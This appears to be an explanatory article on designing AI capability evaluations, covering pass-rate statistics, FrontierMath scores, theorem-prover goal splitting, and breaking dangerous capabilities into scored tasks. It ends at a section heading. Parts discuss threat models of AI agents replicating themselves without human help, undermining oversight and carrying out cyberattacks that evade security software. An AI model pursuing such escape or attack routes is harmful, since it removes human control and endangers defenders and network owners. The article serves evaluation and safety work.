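# Splitting hard tasks and grading their difficulty in AI capability evaluations

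## Why one pass rate fails on hard tasks

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator, who may work for the system's developer, a government institute or an independent group, gives the system a set of tasks under fixed conditions, grades the results and reports a score. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or undermining human oversight of AI. In a call for research proposals, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving explained that much AI governance now relies on these evaluations because of "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees in advance to take a specific step, such as pausing the training of more powerful models or improving security, if its systems reach a given capability threshold. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can all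 agree to such a commitment, because it takes effect only once a system reaches the threshold. But someone has to be able to tell when that happens, and the funder worried that evaluation methods were not mature enough to show it.

The system under test is usually an agent, meaning a language model together with the software (the scaffold) that prompts it repeatedly and lets it use tools over many steps. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest way to score an agent, which is to run it N times on the same task and divide the number of successes by N. The result, called the pass rate, is an unbiased estimate of the agent's true chance of success, meaning that the estimates would average out to the true value if the set of N runs were repeated many times. On benchmarks with many tasks, evaluators often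 run the agent once per task and report the share of tasks it solves, which is also called a pass rate.

A single pass rate works well in the middle of the range. But a dangerous-capability evaluation is ultimately about a hard and consequential goal, such as a complete cyberattack on a well-defended network. Agents may fail almost every end-to-end run (an attempt at the whole goal with no help or head start) for years, and then a later agent may succeed almost every time. A test has a floor effect when scores bunch at or near zero, so that agents of different ability look alike. A ceiling effect is the same problem with scores at or near the maximum.

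### What a score of zero leaves open

If an agent's true chance of success on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on p, because with any higher p, ten straight failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The bound falls to about 3% after a hundred straight failures and about 0.3% after a thousand; beyond a few dozen, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. An agent that scores 0 out of 10 could therefore still have a one in four chance of success on each run. For most dangerous capabilities that would be alarming, particularly if someone misusing the agent can try as often as they like.

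The number of runs needed to see one success grows quickly as tasks get harder. Højmark and colleagues note that the expected number is 1/p, where p is the agent's pass rate, so a task that an agent solves once in 1,000 tries takes 1,000 runs on average. A batch of 1,000 runs still has a 37% chance of containing no success, and an evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one needs about 3,000.

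The floor also hides differences between agents. An agent that succeeds in 5% of runs is fifty times as likely to succeed as one that succeeds in 0.1%. But if each gets ten runs, both will score zero about 59% of the time, and the evaluator will then report no progress from the weaker agent to the stronger one.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, had 50 problems. Epoch published two and scored agents on the other 48. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the problem writers were mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did several weeks of research in their own field and condensed the finding into a question with an automatically checkable answer. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported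 that in mid-July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, or three problems, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%. These scores are not enough to rank the last three models against each other or to place them clearly behind o4-mini, because 0 out of 48 still leaves an upper bound of about 6% on a model's pass rate if the problems are treated as draws from a larger pool.

When a model solves almost no problems, a few chance events can change its pass rate substantially. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Grok 4 at 2%, plus or minus 2 points, based on one solved problem in 48 attempts. Eight of those attempts hit connection errors, which the scoring rules generally counted as wrong answers. Other models had already solved the one problem that Grok 4 got, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* counted only three Tier 4 problems that any model had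 solved. GPT-5 Pro did better later in 2025, but its results also varied between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four of them in both.

A model may score zero on a problem only because it had too few attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a test of this possibility with GPT-5 in October 2025. Epoch randomly drew ten problems that the model had not solved in any earlier run and gave it 100 more tries at each, for a total of 132 per problem. GPT-5 solved none of them. By the formula above, the upper bound on its pass rate for each problem is about 2%, and Epoch reasonably ruled out a "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve given another hundred tries.

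Repeating the test can show little more than this, and the result applies only to the agent tested. It doesn't measure how far that agent fell short, so it helps little in predicting how the next agent will do. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that one model scored 87% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers in June 2026, although Epoch had by then corrected many of the problems.

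### From floor to ceiling in fourteen months

Tier 4 of FrontierMath developed the opposite problem, saturation, within about a year. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to 量子位. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems that autumn, or 13%, and Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, both on a corrected set of problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for its new model. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

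These scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch raised the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt) tenfold in November 2025, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website. The larger change came in June 2026, when an update fixed errors in 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, leaving 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Still, the corrections cannot explain much of the climb. They left 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged, and all the models of July 2025 had together solved three, while a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. For perhaps eight months, from autumn 2025 to June 2026, the leading scores were far enough from both 0% and 100% to be informative.

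A perfect or near-perfect score has the same statistical weakness as a zero, but in the opposite direction. Ten successes in ten runs give a lower confidence bound of 74% on the true success rate. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 100 runs, so it may look identical to one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and fails a tenth as often.

OpenAI ran into this problem in its own cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra, run without the public version's safeguards, scored 100%, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the older flaws might have been familiar to the models, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's score was about a quarter higher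 than Sol's on the old version, but about seven times as high on the new one. Some of the drop in scores probably comes from lost familiarity rather than greater difficulty, so the sevenfold ratio is not a clean measure either. But Astra could not have led by more than 21.5 points on the old version, because it had already reached the maximum score.

When a test becomes too easy, a harder replacement may produce scores near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open as of August 2026, in a form that a computer can verify. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, within a month of scoring 97.6% on another FrontierMath set. The sets differ in format as well as difficulty, since the other set asks for a checkable answer rather than a complete formal proof. Neither score gives much idea of how Astra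 would do on problems somewhere in between.

Gaps in a set of tests can leave dangerous capabilities undetected, and *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to calculate the chance of detection. The paper orders tests on a single scale by the severity of the danger each can detect. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated, which is a lower bound because the system may be more dangerous than the tests have shown. The sensitivity of each part of the scale is the rate at which tests there detect what the system can do. Once a system has crossed a threshold, the chance that the evaluator knows it is 1 − exp(−A), where A is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level.

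In an invented example, the threshold is 50 and the sensitivity is 0.1 per point. When a system reaches 60, A is 1 and the chance of detection is 63%. If there are no tests between 50 and 60, the chance stays at zero until the system passes 60 and reaches 63% only at 70, so the alarm comes 10 points late, the full width of the gap. Putting all danger on one scale is a strong simplification, but the lesson about gaps does not seem to depend on it.

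### Why progress on long tasks looks sudden

Hard goals tend to be long, and length pushes scores towards the floor. Højmark and colleagues point out that agent tasks demand many steps in sequence, so that a single mistake can derail everything after it. A slight improvement in an agent's error rate can then produce a dramatic rise in its success on the whole task, and observers may take this for a new ability that emerged from nowhere. If the steps are independent and every one of them must succeed, the chance of completing the task is the per-step reliability multiplied by itself once for each step:

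| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 88% |

Suppose three successive agents complete each step of a 32-step task with 90%, 95% and 99% reliability. An evaluator who runs each agent end to end ten times will probably see no successes from the first, about two from the second and about seven from the third. The capability would seem to have appeared over two releases. An evaluator who scored individual steps would see the error rate fall from 10% to 5% to 1%, and could have anticipated the change while the end-to-end score was still zero.

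Single-step tests can also make it hard to tell agents apart, because scores of 90%, 95% and 99% are all near the ceiling and it takes many runs to distinguish them. The same agent can score close to the maximum on every part of a goal and still score zero on the whole. Tasks of intermediate length are more informative here. In the 8-step column, the three agents score 43%, 66% and 92%.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and failures tend to cluster. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half its runs and 81% in the other half, it averages 90% per step, but its success rate over 32 steps is about 36%, more than ten times the 3% in the table. Small tasks are therefore not a full substitute for the large one. Coefficient Giving asked for both. It reasoned that subtasks help distinguish between low levels of performance,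 but that a high score should require the agent to work out which subtasks are necessary and chain them together without supervision.

Evaluators who want more than a single pass rate usually follow roughly the same steps. They first split the target goal, either into component tasks that each test one required ability or into milestones within a long task. They then rate each task's difficulty, either by the time a skilled person needs (the basis of the "time horizons" often quoted for AI agents) or by applying item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to the pattern of successes and failures. Next, they choose tasks spread across the range where agents differ, run the agents with a serious effort to get their best performance, and score partial progress as well as full success. They use those scores to estimate the chance of achieving the whole goal, and check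 that the difficulty ratings and the estimate hold up before deciding how close the agent is to the threshold. The first step, splitting, is easy to get wrong. Automated theorem proving is a good place to study it because a machine can verify that solutions to the parts combine into a solution to the whole problem.

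## How theorem provers split goals and rate problems

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language precise enough for a computer to check line by line, using a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle. The proof assistant keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. At the start, the list holds only the theorem. The proof's writer, a person or an AI system, gives commands called tactics, each of which either proves a goal or replaces it with sub-goals. For example, a tactic can replace the goal "P and Q" with two goals, P and Q. The assistant rejects any tactic that doesn't apply, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

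The writer can also state a lemma, an intermediate claim to prove separately and then use. In Lean, the writer can put the word "sorry" in place of the lemma's proof, and Lean checks the rest of the argument as if the lemma held. A proof with such gaps is called a proof sketch. Most of the systems below write a sketch and then fill the gaps.

### One theorem and two lemmas

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, use the theorem that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. Their own sketch has more steps, but two lemmas are enough:

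- Lemma 1: 28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28.
- Lemma 2: 28(a − 5/28)² ≥ 0.

If both lemmas hold, 28a² − 10a + 1 is at least 3/28, and the theorem follows. A proof assistant can verify this inference while the proofs of both lemmas are still blank. The remaining work is to prove Lemma 1 by multiplying out the bracket and Lemma 2 by noting that a square is never negative.

The check on the sketch shows that the two lemmas together imply the theorem, but not that the lemmas are true. Suppose a sketch relied on the single lemma 28a² − 10a ≥ 0. The checker would accept the sketch because the theorem follows from the lemma, but the lemma is false (at a = 0.1 the left side is −0.72), so it can never be proved. Nor does the check show that the split has made the problem easier, since a lemma that restates the theorem would also pass.

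The check also doesn't show that any lemma is necessary, in the sense that a prover has to prove it on the way to the theorem. The expression 28a² − 10a + 1 also equals (5a − 1)² + 3a², which can't be negative, and a proof using this needs neither lemma. Necessity in this sense differs from logical implication, because in ordinary logic any true lemma follows trivially from any true theorem.

Success on the parts is therefore stronger evidence than failure. Proving both lemmas is enough to prove the theorem, but a prover that fails on Lemma 1 may still prove the theorem another way. A test made up of only the two lemmas would miss that.

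An AND/OR tree records both facts. A goal is an OR node, because any one route to it will do, and a route is an AND node, because it needs all of its sub-goals. The tree for the theorem above begins like this:

- 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 (any one route)
  - Complete the square (both sub-goals)
    - Lemma 1
    - Lemma 2
  - Write a sum of squares (both sub-goals)
    - 28a² − 10a + 1 = (5a − 1)² + 3a²
    - (5a − 1)² + 3a² ≥ 0
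  - Use the discriminant (both sub-goals)
    - 10² − 4 × 28 × 1 is negative
    - A quadratic with a positive leading coefficient and a negative discriminant is always positive

Each sub-goal is also an OR node with its own routes. The splitting rules in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that proves computer programs correct, follow the same logic. To prove "P and Q", the model writes a lemma for each part, but to prove "P or Q" it needs to prove only one part. To prove that something with a given property exists, it needs only one example.

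To show from the tree that a prover can't reach a goal, someone would have to show that it fails on every route, and nobody can list all the routes to a hard theorem. (Calculating a probability of success over several routes raises further problems, which belong with the estimation of the whole goal.)

### Sketches and graded statements in 2022

In the method of Jiang and colleagues, a person or a language model first drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. A second language model, Codex, translates the draft into a formal sketch for Isabelle and leaves gaps for the small steps. An automated prover then tries to fill every gap, using Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool and 11 standard tactics. The attempt fails if any gap remains.

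"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" reports results on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised problems at the level of high-school competitions, whose test half has 244 problems. The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of these. With up to 100 sketches per problem, the full method solved 39.3% from human drafts and 38.9% from drafts by the largest version of Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text.

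An ablation (a rerun with one component removed) gives some idea of where the gain came from. When Codex had to write complete proofs, with no gaps for the prover to fill, the score fell nine points to 30.3%. Those proofs still had intermediate steps, so the drop measures the benefit of handing small steps to a tool that is good at them, rather than the benefit of having intermediate steps.

In the same experiments, whether the prover solved a problem could depend on which proof it started from. It solved one problem, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, with a draft by Minerva but not with the human proof. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the human proof left gaps too large for the prover to fill. With 200 sketches per problem, the prover solved 209 problems across both halves of the benchmark using 100 different Minerva drafts per problem, and 203 using a single human proof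 per problem. Of 50 Minerva drafts that had led to valid formal proofs, 21 were wrong. In 13 of those cases, the prover had made little use of the draft and found its own proof.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) gave a model easier theorems alongside the hard ones instead of splitting the hard ones. Their program generated 5,600 inequalities by composing well-known ones, with one setting for the depth of composition (0 to 6) and another for the complexity of the expressions. Difficulty depended mainly on depth. The model attempted the statements, Lean checked its proofs, and the model trained on the valid ones before trying again.

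At depth 6, repeated attempts without training never produced a proof. With training between attempts, the model eventually proved 6 of the 800 statements at that depth, although nobody had given it an example proof that deep. The generator had set the difficulty scale before any prover ran, which is unusual and useful. A set of 327 competition-style exercises that Polu and colleagues formalised by hand worked less well. The model solved 100 of them, and they took this as a sign that the set had too few problems at the right levels.

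### Splitting the parts again

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* splits a theorem only once, so if one sub-goal is too hard to prove, the whole attempt fails. Later systems split the difficult sub-goal again.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had a large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, plan a proof in prose and write a matching Lean sketch. Their pipeline turned each gap in the sketch into a separate theorem and passed it to a much smaller prover with 7 billion parameters. Once the smaller model had proved all these theorems, the pipeline combined the results into a proof of the original theorem.

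The pipeline adds the earlier sub-goals to each new theorem as premises, so a prover working on the third lemma may assume the first two. *DreamProver* (2026) has a similar rule in its instructions for extracting sub-goals, which also forbid changing any conclusion. Success on such a sub-goal shows only what the prover can do when given the earlier results.

This process yielded hundreds of problems that the small model could not prove whole, although it had proved every part. Ren and colleagues selected these cases as training data, so the cases are evidence that splitting can work when a direct proof fails, but not of how often it does. The 244 problems in the practice half of miniF2F give a better indication. The planner and the small prover together solved 220 of them during training. The final model, almost a hundred times the size of the small prover, then made 8,192 attempts at each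 of the remaining 24 and solved two.

That final model, trained on the combined plans and proofs, solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts each. It also solved 49 of 658 problems on PutnamBench, which draws on a hard undergraduate competition. During training, the model often proved theorems without following the lemmas in its own plan. Accuracy improved when Ren and colleagues added a penalty for this, especially on theorems that need many steps. The small version of the model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one did not, by using facts about the sizes of finite sets that never appeared in the large model's proofs.

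Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, made the splitting fully recursive. Their system combines a specialised prover with a general-purpose "reasoner", in the best configuration Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and works through these steps:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up relevant results in Lean's mathematical library, writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch.
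3. The reasoner extracts each gap as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that these theorems together give the original one.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each sub-goal.
5. For every sub-goal still open, the reasoner judges whether the statement is true and properly formulated. If it is not, the system goes back and repairs the sketch.
6. The reasoner tries to write a short proof itself.
7. Whatever remains goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right, up to five levels deep.

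Step 5 exists because false lemmas, like the one in the quadratic example, pass the sufficiency check in step 3 and then waste every later attempt.

Hilbert solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems and 462 of 660 on PutnamBench. Varambally and colleagues also varied the permitted depth of splitting. The miniF2F score was about 75% with no splitting and 98.4% with two levels. However, the 75% baseline gives the prover only four attempts, and the same prover reaches 92.2% without splitting when it has 8,192 attempts. More attempts alone would account for about 18 of the 25 points between the baseline and Hilbert's best score, leaving about 7 for the splitting, the reasoner and the library search combined.

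In a cleaner comparison, the reasoner was not allowed to prove sub-goals, so the prover did all of the proving. Scores still rose with depth, but this version needed more levels to reach a similar result. This is reasonable evidence that splitting itself helps, at least when a strong model chooses the split.

The qualification matters a lot on PutnamBench. Hilbert solved 462 problems, but only 88 when the open model gpt-oss-120b replaced its reasoner and the prover and procedure stayed the same. The prover alone, with a chance to correct its errors, had solved 86 of 644, so the recursive procedure added essentially nothing with a weak planner. Some of the difference must come from the short proofs that the reasoner writes, but much of the difficulty of a hard theorem seems to lie in finding a good way to split it, which a test with ready-made sub-goals leaves out.

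### The decomposing provers of 2026

Recursive splitting has since become common. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies it to proofs about computer programs, again trying a direct proof first and writing a sketch only if that fails. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), one agent may edit only the plan, another may edit only the Lean code, and a third only answers true-or-false questions, such as whether a lemma that is hard to prove is correct as stated.

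Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, report some of the most ambitious results. Their system stores claims in a directed acyclic graph, which is like a tree except that several parents can share one sub-goal. Before any agent starts on the sub-goals, Lean must verify that they imply the parent. Agents can then work on independent sub-goals in parallel, and the system records useful lemmas and failed attempts.

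Chen and colleagues worked on research proofs from a collection of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 121 manuscripts in theoretical computer science, 22 lacked a complete formal proof, and they describe three that Turing Agent finished. The hardest of the three, about random logical formulas, involved 108 verified auxiliary claims.

These proofs also contain the clearest examples of sub-goals that were sufficient but not necessary. In one case the system planned eight sub-goals, then dropped the plan when it found that it could connect the target to an existing theorem. In another it verified lemmas that the final proof never used. It also changed the constructions in the original proofs. In a simplified example from Chen and colleagues, the original argument needs a number C at least as large as both A and B and takes the larger of the two.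 The system chose A + B + 1 because the later inequalities then followed by simple arithmetic. An evaluator who scored these runs against the steps of the published proofs would have marked successful work as missing.

The advantage of explicit decomposition is less clear on an established benchmark. Chen and colleagues ran several systems on 248 theorems from RLMEval, a set based on real formalisation projects. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Turing Agent proved 82.7%, while Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent with no such decomposition rule built in, proved 86.7%. With GLM-5.3, Turing Agent led by 2.4 points. These comparisons change the whole scaffold, so they can't isolate the effect of splitting, but they suggest that a capable agent can now organise a proof reasonably well without a fixed procedure.

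### Rating a problem by which provers fail

Researchers who built automated theorem provers needed to know which test problems were hard long before language models could write proofs. In the early 1990s, Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner began a library of problems called TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers). Before then, developers had reported results on small sets of problems that they chose themselves and sometimes tuned by hand to suit their systems.

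TPTP's *Problem and System Ratings* summarises how the library rates a problem's difficulty. The method first removes any prover that another prover subsumes, meaning that the other solves all the same problems and at least one more. The rating is then the fraction of the remaining provers that fail on the problem, so 0 means that all of them solve it and 1 means that none do.

Suppose there are five problems. Prover A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prover B solves 1, 2 and 4, and prover C solves only problem 1. A and B each subsume C, so C doesn't count. The table shows the ratings with and without C. It also shows how they change after adding either a prover D that solves problems 1 to 4 or a prover E that solves 1, 3 and 5.

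| Problem | A, B and C all counted | C removed | D arrives | E arrives instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Removing C keeps weak provers from making every problem look hard, but the ratings still depend heavily on which provers remain. D subsumes A and B, so it becomes the only prover that counts, and every rating is either zero or one. E has unusual strengths and raises the ratings of problems 2 and 4, although every prover that could solve them before still can. A small pool also makes the ratings coarse. Item response theory partly addresses the dependence on the pool by estimating the solvers' ability and the problems' difficulty together.

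This dependence is partly useful to TPTP, because the problems stay the same, so when ratings fall, provers have improved. But a rating of 1 hides large differences, just as a score of zero does for an agent. TPTP's *Progress in ATP* counts the problems that once had this rating and were later rated lower. Of those released in version 3 of the library, which all looked equally hard at the start, provers first solved 252 during version 3, 284 during version 4, 355 during version 5, 82 during version 6 and 59 during version 7. The field's annual competition leaves out the easiest problems and the unsolved ones, using only those rated from 0.21 to 0.99, according to TPTP's *Systems, Problems, and Ranking*.

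A rating also applies only to one exact version of a problem. TPTP's manual warns that adding lemmas or leaving out irrelevant formulas makes a different problem, even if researchers keep using the old name. Likewise, once an evaluator adds a hint to a problem, the old rating no longer applies.

### Why proof length is a poor substitute

Proof length is an appealing measure of difficulty because measuring it doesn't require a pool of provers. Polu and colleagues trained a model to estimate how many tactics a goal would take, and their search favoured goals expected to take fewer. This solved 56.3% of theorems from Lean's library in a single attempt, compared with 55.6% for a version that predicted only success or failure. So length carries some information, though the gain over the simpler signal was small.

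Proof length is a flawed measure of difficulty. It depends on the language, since Lean proofs are typically a tenth as long as proofs in Metamath, an older system without Lean's high-level tactics. It also depends on how people count steps, since Polu and colleagues treated a compound tactic as a single step. Finally, it depends on the prover. Over nine rounds of training, the share of the library's training theorems that the model could prove rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, while the average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0, even though the additional theorems were probably harder.

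Proof length also can't rate theorems that no prover has solved, where a rating would be most useful, because there is no proof to measure. Polu and colleagues had to put such goals in a separate category, as if their proofs were infinitely long.

The most serious fault of rating theorems by proof length is that steps are not equally hard. Lean can prove the quadratic theorem above in one line, with a general tactic for inequalities, if the writer supplies the hint that (5a − 1)² and a² are never negative. Its length rates the theorem as about as easy as possible, but all the difficulty is in thinking of the hint. Polu and colleagues judged that their models were limited mainly by being unable to chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. Counting only the non-trivial steps would give a better rating than counting all of them, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify.

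### What carries over to agents

Like a theorem prover, an evaluator of dangerous capabilities can use an AND/OR tree to distinguish components that the agent needs all of from alternatives where one is enough. As in theorem proving, failure on a component doesn't rule out success, because the agent may reach the target goal by a route the evaluator didn't think of. Low scores on a list of components are therefore weak evidence of safety unless the list covers the plausible routes.

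Lean rejects a proof sketch that lacks a lemma its argument relies on, before anyone works on the parts. In capability evaluations, no comparable program can verify that an agent able to find a software flaw, write code that exploits it and stay undetected, each as a separate task, could carry out the whole attack. If the evaluator has left out a step, the omission may not show until an agent passes every component and fails the full attack.

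Proved lemmas also combine more reliably than an agent's actions. A proved lemma stays proved, and later steps can rely on it however it was proved. An agent's actions, however, change its surroundings. It may finish the first part of an attack in a way that alerts the defenders or uses up the time for the second, so succeeding at each part from a clean start doesn't guarantee succeeding at both in sequence. Provers can also make thousands of attempts, because the checker discards the failures and they have no other effect. An agent attacking a defended network may get only one attempt, and it may not be able to tell whether a step has worked.

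Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues had Turing Agent translate 143 theorems from recent papers into Lean. Lean accepted the form of 97% to 99% of the translations, depending on the model, but only 57% to 62% also passed a review of their meaning by another language model. The reviewing model can make mistakes too, so these percentages are approximate, but reviewer error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 points. Designers of agent evaluations similarly have to judge whether a task represents the capability it is meant to test. They also have to rely on expert judgement and end-to-end runs to determine whether solving the parts of a task is enough to solve the whole.

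## Splitting a dangerous capability into tasks

METR, an independent evaluation group then called ARC Evals, tried to find out how close AI agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). A system has this ability if it can make money, buy more computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and try another approach when one fails, all without human help.

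They wrote 12 smaller tasks instead of testing that from end to end. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. All were chosen to be easier than the goal itself, and they were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate in messy real conditions could do most or all of them. Widespread failure would therefore suggest that an agent was not close to replicating, though failure on any one task would mean little.

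The evaluators also varied the obstacles between tasks. Their agents often failed to open accounts with online services. If every task had required a new account, all the scores might have stayed at zero until agents learned to open one, and then risen together. In most tasks, the evaluators therefore supplied an account to see how the agent handled the other steps.

Four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude models, each tried all 12 tasks. The published results list 9 of the 48 runs as complete and 3 as partially complete, and all four agents failed to complete the same eight tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the goal, but they did not conclude the same about the next generation. The tasks were also only a sample of the work involved in replication, not a full set of steps towards it, so even a perfect score would not have shown how much more an agent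 needed to be able to do.

### From a threat to a list of tasks

A more systematic approach starts from a threat model, a description of who might do harm with an AI system and how. The evaluator then works through these steps:

1. State the target goal and the decision that depends on the evaluation.
2. List the stages on each plausible route to the goal.
3. Mark the stages that a route can't do without.
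4. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers back today.
5. Write tasks for the bottlenecks and set the level of success that would count as dangerous.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how the early steps narrow the later ones. A decision-maker must choose whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision-maker cares only about the coming year, sites in their own jurisdiction, and developers who already work there.

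These limits remove several stages from the test. An insider already knows the site, so the evaluator doesn't need to test whether the AI system can research it from outside, and a developer can already program. This insider lacks the skill to move through the site's network and run harmful code without security software stopping it. Gekker and colleagues make this skill the critical capability. They suggest a 10% success rate for the system's code as one possible threshold.

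A stage can be necessary for an attack and still not need a test if a human attacker can do it without the AI. If the threat is an agent acting alone, no human is there to do the stages it fails at, so every necessary stage matters, including ones that people find trivial, such as opening a web account.

Few stages are necessary on every route. For example, an attacker who exploits a software flaw needs to find one, but an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password does not. The evaluator therefore needs a separate list of stages for each route, as in the AND/OR trees used in theorem proving.

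Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied a similar procedure on a large scale in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, selected seven representative types of attack, and compared them using a standard list of seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's aim. They used incident records and a survey of experts to make rough estimates of how much time, effort and knowledge each stage had required. They looked for bottlenecks among the most demanding stages, because they expected AI to add most to the danger by making those stages easier.

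This method finds the stages where help would matter most to a human attacker, but an agent may get stuck at different stages. Besides bottlenecks, Gekker and colleagues would look at capabilities that handle the hardest parts of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

Once the evaluator has a list of stages, there are four common ways to turn it into scored tasks. They differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the agent:

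| Way of splitting | What the agent attempts | Who makes the plan | Who joins the parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | The whole task | The agent | The agent | Share of checkpoints reached |
| Component tasks | One ability at a time | The evaluator | Nobody | Success rate for each ability |
| Easier versions | The whole task with help, or only its later part | Partly the evaluator | Partly the evaluator | Success with and without help |
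| Requirement tree | The whole task | The agent | The agent | Weighted average of requirements met |

### Milestones along one long task

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 harmless computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react when a new email changes the situation partway through. Automated checks compare the final state of the computer with an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

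The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8%. On the longest tasks, completion rates fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. The checkpoints could therefore still distinguish agents where pass/fail scores would have been near zero.

Milestones still test planning, joining the parts and recovering from errors, because the agent works through the whole task. These were the agents' main weaknesses in *OSWorld 2.0*. Agents carried out individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and spent under 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

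Milestones can fail to measure an agent's ability at the later stages of a task, since an agent that gets stuck early may never reach them. This is a particular problem when the checkpoints form a single chain. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) takes its checkpoints for security challenges from published solutions, and every challenge has one route with the steps in a fixed order. An agent that can't pass an early step scores zero on all the steps that depend on it, even if it could have done them.

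*OSWorld 2.0* allows for other routes by checking only the final state, with the checks in no particular order, but useful progress may leave no trace there. Crediting each milestone as the agent reaches it avoids this problem, but the agent then keeps the credit even if it later undoes the work. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) tested a scorer of this kind on 14 runs in which the agent had reversed its earlier progress, and it detected none of the reversals.

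Milestones also take more work to build than it might seem. For each *OSWorld 2.0* task, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules, two people independently did the task from start to finish, and several leading AI agents then attempted it to expose loopholes. The developers warn, for example, that if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checks cover only the places along the way, a driving route would earn the same credit.

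### Separate tasks for separate abilities

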